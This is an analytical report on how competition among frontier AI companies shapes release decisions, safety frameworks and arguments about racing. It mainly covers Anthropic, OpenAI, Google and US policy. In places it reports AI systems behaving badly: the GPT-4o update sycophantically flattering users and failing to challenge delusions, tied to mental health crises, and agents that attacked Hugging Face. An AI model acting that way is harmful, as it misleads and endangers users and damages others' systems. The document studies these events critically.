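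None of these accounts shows a company weakening a safeguard to keep its staff. Google comes closest, because it lost Shazeer over its refusal to release a chatbot and later regretted its timidity. But the documents and witness accounts from the winter of 2022 to 2023 point to ChatGPT as the reason Google changed course, not the risk of more resignations.

Fear of losing staff could easily influence a release without leaving a trace, because a manager may act on it even if nobody has threatened to resign. In the invented example used earlier, a company without a close rival comes out $80 million ahead by waiting six weeks. If there is a 5% chance that its best team will quit over the delay, and getting the team back would cost $2.7 billion, as it did Google, the expected cost of waiting rises by $135 million. That is more than the company would gain by waiting, so it releases.

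It is easier to document people leaving because a company loosened its limits. After Google agreed in April 2026 to let the military use its technology, several employees said publicly that they were leaving over the deal. One was Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. People there told Axios that the deal often came up in exit interviews and that low morale was contributing to model delays, according to *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Others blamed the low morale on being a step behind competitors, so Google may have been losing people for being too slow as well as for being too permissive.

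Google denies that morale has held back its models or that many people left over the contract. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accept. Google did not give the departure rate, and an overall rate would not show the loss of a few people as valuable as Shazeer and Jumper.

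## Must a company be at the frontier to make AI safer?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully, not to stop building it. Their reasoning, much of which also appears in OpenAI's early documents, has four steps:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not a careful company takes part.
2. The leading companies set the industry's norms, inform lawmakers and do the most relevant safety research.
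3. A company that falls behind loses this influence.
4. A careful company should therefore keep up with the leaders, even at some risk.

This influence argument is an unusual source of competitive pressure because it is most persuasive to people who take the danger seriously. A safety team can tell an impatient investor that a launch is too risky, but it has a harder time answering executives who say that a delay would let someone worse take the lead.

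Each step in the argument for staying at the frontier weakens a reason for restraint. If someone else will release a similar model anyway, withholding one prevents little harm. If the best safety research requires the biggest models, a company can count training one as safety work. If influence depends on staying ahead, each week of testing costs the company money and also reduces its ability to make AI safer.

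The invented release decision from earlier shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the company cares about outsiders as much as itself, so it counts the full $2 billion that six weeks of testing is worth to everyone. It also believes that, by staying in the lead, it can persuade rivals to adopt safeguards that lower the chance of another $200 billion disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth $20 billion. If the delay brings a 10% chance of losing the lead and all of that influence, it costs $2 billion in expected influence plus $120 million in lost business. This is more than the testing is worth, so the company releases the model without it.

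If a company in second place would keep four-fifths of the influence, the expected loss of influence falls to $400 million. The delay then costs $520 million in all, so the company waits. The case for racing can therefore depend on how much influence a company loses by slipping from first place to second.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). In it, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient."

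In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety precautions.

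Under this clause, the world needs a careful leader, but the leader doesn't have to be OpenAI. The clause's weakness is that OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and a company that distrusts its competitors may never find one that qualifies. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarizes an essay arguing that Anthropic already qualifies and that OpenAI should give up the race. OpenAI has not done so. It came closest in November 2023, when its directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, but there is no sign that they invoked the Charter.

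OpenAI later cited the clause as one way its structure supported a good outcome. But in April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list that did not repeat the promise. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work." That could cover more situations than the clause, because it doesn't depend on a careful rival taking the lead. However, it has no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds.

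### Why Anthropic wanted large models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the research case most fully. The company thought that many of the most serious problems might appear only in AI with nearly human abilities. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers need to see how such methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on them could produce compelling evidence of it.

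Anthropic acknowledged the danger in this plan. It wanted to avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but it also didn't want "excessive caution" to limit careful researchers to systems far behind the frontier. In *Anthropic*, a note on the essay, Matuschak objected that the essay ignored the incentives of founders, funders and employees, who all stood to gain from going faster. Matuschak also asked why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

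Not all safety research needs a frontier model. In a March 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Dario Amodei said that university researchers could do some of it with limited or no access to large models. His example was part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. In 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access, so that they can study the newest models without training any. This further weakens the argument that a company must be at the frontier to do safety research. But the evaluators depend on the developer's consent, and they can't decide how it trains its next model.

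### The chatbot Anthropic withheld

Anthropic says it trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, places the decision that summer, when the company had roughly 50 employees. Amodei feared that a launch would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected the decision had been right, but said it was "not totally clear-cut."

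Perrigo estimated that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars. It also gave the company influence, because many people in AI safety saw it as a sign of sincerity and trusted Amodei's warnings more than Altman's. This is hard to reconcile with the influence argument, which treats holding back as a loss of influence.

On March 8, 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic wrote that it had begun to deploy Claude because the model was no longer so far ahead of "the public state of the art." By this reasoning, a rival's launch removes the reason for restraint, since releasing the withheld model would no longer push the field forward. But ChatGPT can't fully explain the decision to deploy Claude. In an investor pitch that TechCrunch obtained that spring, Anthropic wrote that it had "fully committed" to commercialization in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came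 out, so ChatGPT may mainly have made releasing Claude easier to justify.

### From staying close to setting records

Amodei's early public statements suggested that Anthropic would follow the leaders. In the 2022 interview he said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organizations'. He said Anthropic needed only models "reasonably close to state of the art" for its safety work.

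Some people heard a firmer promise in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, reportedly understood from Amodei that the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. Another person who talked with Amodei in October 2022 recalled a policy that Anthropic would study the strongest models internally and release only second-best ones. An Anthropic researcher replied that staff had only ever described a general strategy, not a commitment. People who looked for a public version of the promise did not find one.

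By contrast, Anthropic's investor pitch described plans to raise as much as $5 billion and build "Claude-Next," a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up." If falling behind is permanent, the third step of the influence argument becomes much stronger. But Anthropic was asking for money, so it had reason to exaggerate the urgency. It may also have meant only that newcomers could not catch up, while it stayed level with OpenAI.

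In March 2024 Anthropic announced that its Claude 3 models set "new industry benchmarks" (AIwire, *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family*, 2024). Willison pointed out in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (2024) that the largest was the first model to beat GPT-4 consistently since GPT-4's release a year earlier.

In Anthropic's defense, Claude 3 overtook an old model, GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022. OpenAI probably had better models in development. Anthropic had also changed the basis for its restraint. Since September 2023, its policy had set limits according to the safeguards a model needed rather than what rivals had released. Amodei saw no conflict between being cautious and building a leading model, because he thought people could learn how dangerous AI is only by building and studying powerful systems.

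Critics reply that Anthropic benefited from its reputation for staying behind the frontier and never announced that it had changed course. On the public evidence, Anthropic abandoned a strategy but did not break a published promise. It is unclear whether it broke a private one, because the relevant conversations are known mainly from one side.

Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" for competition over safety practices, but in May 2025 Anthropic product lead Michael Gerstenhaber used it to cover making AI more capable as well. At the launch of Claude 4 Opus, he told Fortune (2025) that "this is a race to the top" and that Anthropic wanted to press all labs to improve AI "in a safe way."

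### Would someone else build it anyway?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, made perhaps the best case for the first step in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He said he was "not exactly a neutral party." Karnofsky argued that too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and that these developers would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out and would find it easier to recruit. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left AI development.

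Amodei had described the problem to Perrigo differently, as a prisoner's dilemma in which the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes them for acting responsibly. The difference matters because an agreement to hold back can work only if rivals would rather go slowly. If most want to race, as Karnofsky believes, only laws will help, or safeguards that burden companies very little.

The events of 2022 fit Karnofsky's view poorly. Google and Anthropic were both withholding chatbots, and OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a rumor about Anthropic. Each company's decision depended on what it expected the others to do, so believing that someone will build a system anyway can help make it true. Altman's and Elon Musk's calls for a slowdown in September 2026 also count against Karnofsky's view, although such calls are easy to make when no one has to act on them yet.

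The first step also leaves out when someone else would build the system. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A company that speeds up the whole field may therefore do harm even if a rival would eventually have reached the same point.

### Which safety practices spread?

OpenAI's responses to four of Anthropic's practices are a rough test of the second step. This table includes estimates of what a rival would give up by following Anthropic's example.

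| Anthropic's practice | Cost of copying it | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a finished chatbot, 2022 | High | Launched ChatGPT |
| Publishing a safety framework, 2023 | Low at first | Published its own |
| Refusing some military uses, 2026 | High | Took the work, on terms that critics call looser |
| Giving outside evaluators employee-like access, 2026 | Moderate | Said it would do the same |

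Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they fit Karnofsky's strategy of making safety measures so cheap that competitors will adopt them. He compared it to campaigns that got food companies to promise cage-free eggs. A handful of protesters could succeed because the change cost the companies little, and he estimated compliance with the promises at about 50%, perhaps more. He said the goal was only to improve the situation, and that getting the risk from AI really low would require government policy.

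Even where rivals followed Anthropic, they had other reasons to act. Google DeepMind and OpenAI published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but the White House was also collecting safety promises from AI companies in 2023. Altman agreed to outside evaluators soon after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Competition for staff may have played only a small part in these decisions.

A rival can also copy a company's safety policy without exercising the restraint it calls for. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo in 2024 that such policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive." Two years later, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its own policy.

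### Is second place enough?

Anthropic published its safety framework, its most widely copied practice, in September 2023, when no Claude model matched GPT-4. Amodei had testified before the US Senate two months earlier. He also told TIME in this period that he hoped Anthropic's existence would cause other organizations "to become more like us." A company close behind the leader could evidently get the attention of both lawmakers and rivals.

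In his November 2026 essay, Amodei admitted to "a real tension." He wrote that a leading company can do more to push others toward safer practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He added in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) used that admission against him. By leading, Anthropic pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI faster as well as to adopt its safety practices. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate." If he is right, spreading them does not make up for the extra speed, especially if Anthropic could spread them from second place. The strength of this objection depends on how dangerous the next models are. If Anthropic's practices would keep them safe, getting every company to adopt those practices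 could be worth having powerful AI arrive somewhat sooner.

A better defense of trying to lead is that a company can't easily choose to stay in second place. In 2024 Amodei expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion each to train, and Perrigo noted the trend pointed to $10 billion for the next generation. A company needs strong products to raise that much, and one that aims for second place may end up in fifth. Karnofsky said he had doubted a few years earlier that any company could both compete and put safety first. He thought Anthropic was doing both, but added that "this may not last."

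This defense was stronger when Anthropic was poor. Yet even in early 2023, when it had no model equal to GPT-4, it had Google's backing. By late 2026, it could far more easily afford to let a rival go first.

### When would the argument tell a company to stop?

*Core views* describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic's job would then be to prove this and "sound the alarm" so that the world could prevent dangerous development. The company wrote that it should always act as if this scenario might be real until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

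In later statements, Amodei instead required evidence of danger. In 2024 he told Perrigo that he would want "very strong evidence" before telling governments of a clear and present danger, and that such a warning would not yet be credible. In November 2026 he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These statements don't contradict the earlier one, because a company can act cautiously while it gathers evidence for an alarm. But a company under commercial pressure has reason to prefer the later standard, because it allows training to continue while the evidence is mixed.

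Amodei's view of slowing AI progress has changed as models have improved. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little from such weak models. Amodei compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he feared that a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and he wanted progress to slow.

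The only step in Amodei's plan that Anthropic committed to take alone was admitting outside evaluators. Limits on the speed of development would need other companies to join, and some would need government support because they raise legal problems. Anthropic delayed a training run that year, but in November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

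Taken strictly, the influence argument makes stopping hard to justify at almost any level of danger. If a reckless rival will build the same system anyway, then the more dangerous the system is, the more important it seems for a careful company to build it first. Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but the first step of the argument encourages that kind of rush.

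A company that accepts the argument for being at the frontier should still stop if its own models add more danger than its influence removes, or if stopping would persuade governments and rivals to follow. Neither Amodei's essays nor *Core views* gives a measurable threshold for either case. The company could also stop if another careful company were ahead, and OpenAI's Charter suggested a numerical threshold for that case.

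Anthropic warned in 2023 that the signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot," and that everything might look fine until very powerful systems existed. A company that waits for very strong evidence may therefore have to build the dangerous system to get it.

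## How did caution come to be called irresponsible?

When a company decides whether to release a new model, the evidence about the model's dangers is usually inconclusive, so the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will accept a 5% chance of a serious fault, and its testers can say only that the chance is between 1% and 10%. Nobody can show from that range that the model is safe enough, or that it is too dangerous. The company will therefore wait if the burden is on the people who want to release the model, and release it if the burden is on the people who want to wait.

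AI executives and US officials have moved this burden toward the people who want to wait by making three claims:

- Society learns to handle AI only by using it.
- Delay stores up a larger and more dangerous jump in capability.
- Delay hands the lead to someone worse, usually China.

Each claim implies that delay causes harm. In the hypothetical release decision, a company without a close rival was $80 million better off waiting. If it believed that the delay would also cause $100 million of harm, it would release.

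### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

The first two claims underlie iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models early so that developers and society learn from their use. In the policy's closest precedent, the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI treated release as the decision that needed justifying. That May, it published a somewhat larger version but still withheld the full model, hoping that further research would "give us the confidence to publish larger models."

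Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

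OpenAI spent the nine months before the full release of GPT-2 gathering evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. Because the largest version scored only slightly higher than the next largest, OpenAI became more willing to release it. Another group showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not know of every threat.

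OpenAI gave outside partners the larger versions of GPT-2 before releasing them to the public. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded in its August report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019), that both the staged release and the partnerships were worth repeating. The GPT-2 release is good evidence that a company can learn from limited use, but it is not a reason to release models faster.

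### How OpenAI's account changed

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that people should gain experience with weaker systems to avoid having only "one shot to get it right" with a powerful one, and that gradual change would give governments and institutions time to adapt while the stakes were low. But he promised increasing caution as models approached AGI, and said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the risks of deployment outweighed the benefits.

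Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a new explanation for the company's caution with GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. On that view, it could only practice for the leap by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power," as it had with GPT-2. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe. In that case, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

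Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote on X that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, as iterative deployment recommends, and that none of this caution depended on expecting a leap. He also saw "a burden of proof being set up" in which people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on a concern, and would otherwise "just keep shipping."

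The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. In them, OpenAI gives misuse as its reason for withholding GPT-2 and does not mention a leap to AGI. But OpenAI also called the decision an experiment and hoped it would later help developers of more powerful models, so withholding GPT-2 was partly the kind of practice the 2025 post describes.

OpenAI appears to have softened the disputed passage. The version Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* called the old level of caution "disproportionate," while the current text calls it "outsized." OpenAI also now writes that it "initially" did not release GPT-2, acknowledging that it eventually did.

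Brundage praised most of the post, and other parts of it are more cautious. OpenAI wrote that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expected that some models might be too risky for general release, in which case it could test them in secure settings or limit them to trusted users.

### The update that flattered users

About seven weeks after Brundage's criticism, OpenAI had to decide how much proof it needed to hold back an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which often favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concluded that this addition and other changes had together weakened the existing signal that limited flattery.

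*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI tested a new version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, before launch. In a trial with a small share of users, people preferred HH and were more likely to come back each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was off, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. OpenAI, however, says that some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

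OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and described its choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." It released HH because the trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call." To stop the release, the testers' doubts had to outweigh favorable numbers. This is close to the burden of proof that Brundage had warned about, although the danger was much less severe than those he had in mind.

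The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

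But the previous version, released in late March and known as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying." Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI did not have a default model that flattered users less and pushed back against delusions until it released GPT-5 in August.

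The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. HH can't explain all of these cases, because it was live for only a few days and executives had received the first strange emails from users in March.

After the episode, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when testers' impressions were the only evidence and the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. These changes returned part of the burden of proof to the people who wanted to release a model.

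Competition soon pushed OpenAI away from caution. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen." He said that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

That month Altman also announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. He said adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it. The memo shows that managers saw the safer chatbot's lack of appeal as a competitive problem, though it does not prove that competition caused these changes.

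### Which harms can a company learn from after release?

The GPT-4o update partly supports the claim that people learn from use. Within hours, the public noticed a fault that had looked like an improvement in the small trial. Having many users can also reveal rare problems. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 50% chance of including no such users, while a service with 800 million users has about 560,000.

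But OpenAI could have learned about sycophancy without a public release. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's testers had noticed something was wrong. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people engaged "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

A company also learns from a release only about the problems it looks for. OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

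Learning after release works best when people notice a harm quickly and the company can undo it:

| Harm | When people are likely to notice | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | Within days | Mostly, by restoring an older version |
| Emotional dependence | After weeks or months | Only in part |
| Misuse of a model that anyone can download | After weeks or years | No, because it can't recall the copies |
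| Help with a biological weapon | Possibly only after an attack | No |

A quiet period after a model's release is weak evidence that it won't enable a catastrophe. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance each month that someone will carry out a devastating attack. The chance of no such attack in the first year is 89%. The company could easily mistake its luck for proof that the model is safe, and so release a more capable one.

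A company can learn some of the same lessons from limited use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried a model built for long tasks and saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. It said the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment," although the lessons came from internal use rather than a public release.

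Limited use also has drawbacks. An unreleased model can still do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Schools, courts and lawmakers also cannot adapt to a model that only its developer's staff have used. They need a public release for that, but it can come after the developer has fixed the faults that a smaller group can find.

### Does delay store up a larger jump?

Suppose a company releases a new model every three months, each three units more capable than the last. If it spends six extra weeks testing one of them, the public still gets a three-unit jump, only later. If it skips that model and releases the next one, the jump is six units. Withholding models altogether can therefore make the jump larger, but ordinary testing delays don't. Google kept its chatbots from the public for more than two years, which may have made ChatGPT more of a shock.

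If the company pauses training instead, its models stop improving, so it does not build up a backlog of unreleased capability. But chips and research ideas keep accumulating elsewhere, which could make progress faster once training resumes.

In his 2023 essay, Altman used this argument to support restraint. He wrote that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe" and that AI companies would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. He also thought it might become important for the most advanced companies to limit how quickly they increased the computing power used for new models. If sudden jumps in capability are dangerous, companies can make them smaller by slowing its growth as well as by releasing models more often.

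Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's successive models would differ so little. By September 2026, Amodei thought that AI progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. When each model differs more from the last, experience with one is a poorer guide to the next. More frequent releases would make the steps smaller but also leave less time to learn from each.

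### Falling behind China

Some US officials treated caution as a way to lose. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." A month later OpenAI submitted proposals for the government's AI Action Plan. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), cited Vance's speech approvingly, though he chose a different line, about prosperity and freedom. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing."

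Lehane used this warning to ask for relief from state laws, not to defend shorter safety tests. State lawmakers had already proposed 781 AI-related bills that year. OpenAI's plan included federal testing facilities and technical standards, and it would protect companies that chose to work with the federal government from state rules on frontier model security. Two of the four advantages that Lehane attributed to China depended on state regulation of AI and limits on training with copyrighted material, both of which OpenAI wanted changed.

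Other companies used similar language. Just Security found concern about China's rapid progress in nearly every submission it reviewed. The companies may all have been worried, but they were writing to an administration whose declared policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance," so they had good reason to describe their requests in those terms whatever they believed.

Lehane's main evidence for a narrowing lead was DeepSeek's R1 model, which he called "at best on par with several US models." His description suggests that DeepSeek was a close competitor rather than one about to pull ahead. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones.

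Amodei wrote in September 2026, as Berkowitz reported, that if US companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. By this reasoning, a six-month lead, for example, would easily allow for the 27 days between OpenAI's warning about Astra and its release, but not for a year-long pause. Short delays also add up if they slow the development of later models. Four such delays of a month each would use up two-thirds of a six-month lead if Chinese companies did not slow down.

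Releasing a model can also shorten a company's lead, because rivals can study and imitate it. OpenAI saw a benefit in withholding GPT-2 because fewer organizations would be able to reproduce it at first.

The size of the lead matters less if China also agrees to limits. Amodei wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. In November he welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline does not slow AI development, but setting one up is inconsistent with the idea that the two countries can only race.

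### David Sacks dares the companies to slow down

On September 12, 2026, the leaders of the biggest AI companies endorsed slower development. That day, David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, spread the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Late that night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture."

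*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes more of the post, in which Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it." He told the companies to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel," and to stop seeking an approval process that would override product liability.

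Sacks also questioned whether the alarm was real. He told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

To meet the dare, the companies had to prove their sincerity in the hardest way, by slowing down without legal protection for an agreement or rules that bind their rivals. This was different from calling a slowdown irresponsible. A company that doesn't slow down under those conditions may have been insincere all along, or it may be caught in the collective action problem it described. Sacks was right, though, that the companies had an interest in the rules they proposed, since an approval process could burden their smaller competitors more.

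Relying on product liability, as he prefers, instead of an approval process would also shift the burden of proof from the company before release to injured people afterward. That may work for a faulty chatbot, but not for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company could pay.

By November some executives wanted to put the burden of proof back on development. Anthropic had delayed a model's training in order to improve security, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to their systems' intelligence. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they wanted safeguards in place before each increase in intelligence. The limits would bind OpenAI only once other companies had agreed to them.

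### Did the language cause the decisions?

The reasons for speed in the internal records that have become public are more immediate than those in the public arguments. Altman rushed ChatGPT out because of a rumor about Anthropic. Microsoft and Google then sped up to compete, and Turley's Code Orange was about rivals and daily users. In the reported messages from these cases, no one appeals to China or to society's need to learn.

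For ChatGPT, the public argument looks like an after-the-fact justification. Altman published his essay three months after the launch, and in 2025 OpenAI wrote that people who expected gradual progress had seen ChatGPT as a learning opportunity. But OpenAI had been releasing models in stages since 2019, so it did not invent the idea to excuse that launch.

Fear of China is harder to classify. Coxon thought it sometimes served as an excuse for pushing ahead, but the colleagues he was describing may have sincerely felt it. Amodei has also cited authoritarian states when arguing against a full pause, while supporting slower development that costs his company money. He would have less reason to support that if he were using China only as an excuse.

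An argument that begins as an excuse can still influence the next decision. If a company has announced that deployment helps safety, a tester who asks for a delay has to argue against official policy as well as the launch date. The GPT-4o update fits this pattern, but there is no evidence that anyone cited the March post when OpenAI decided to release HH. A message in which a manager cited iterative deployment or China to overrule a tester would be much stronger evidence, but none has become public.

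## How do written safety promises become conditional on rivals?

Frontier companies have also added competitor clauses to their safety frameworks, which let them change their safeguards in response to what rivals do. Suppose a company promises to hold a model back until its safeguards work, unless a rival has already released a similar model without such safeguards. If a rival does so, the company can release its own model before its safeguards work without breaking its promise.

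### Anthropic's promise to pause, version by version

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with an implied promise to pause and a very narrow exception. According to GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as when a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely unless someone stopped it, and AI itself would help with the defense.

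In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that emergency with a condition that ordinary competition could trigger. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without "equivalent" protections. If it did so, it promised to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote and still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

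| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals affect the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause | Exception only for an emergency caused by a reckless developer |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or release the model | Anthropic may lower safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or its close rivals are demonstrably careful |
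| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" | As in version 3.0 |

Anthropic also loosened parts of the policy without mentioning rivals. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its third level of protection, it narrowed the security standard for that level in what it called a minor revision. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats Anthropic had to protect against, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone a state had compromised.

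### What version 3 changed and what it kept

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its third-level protections among its own commitments. These include classifiers against biological and chemical weapons, controls on who may bypass the classifiers, and payments to people who find ways around them. GovAI found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

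The commitments that Anthropic weakened were for safeguards it had not yet built. For example, it had promised to protect more capable models with security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing their weights, the files that contain the trained model. In version 3 of the policy, this became a recommendation to the industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

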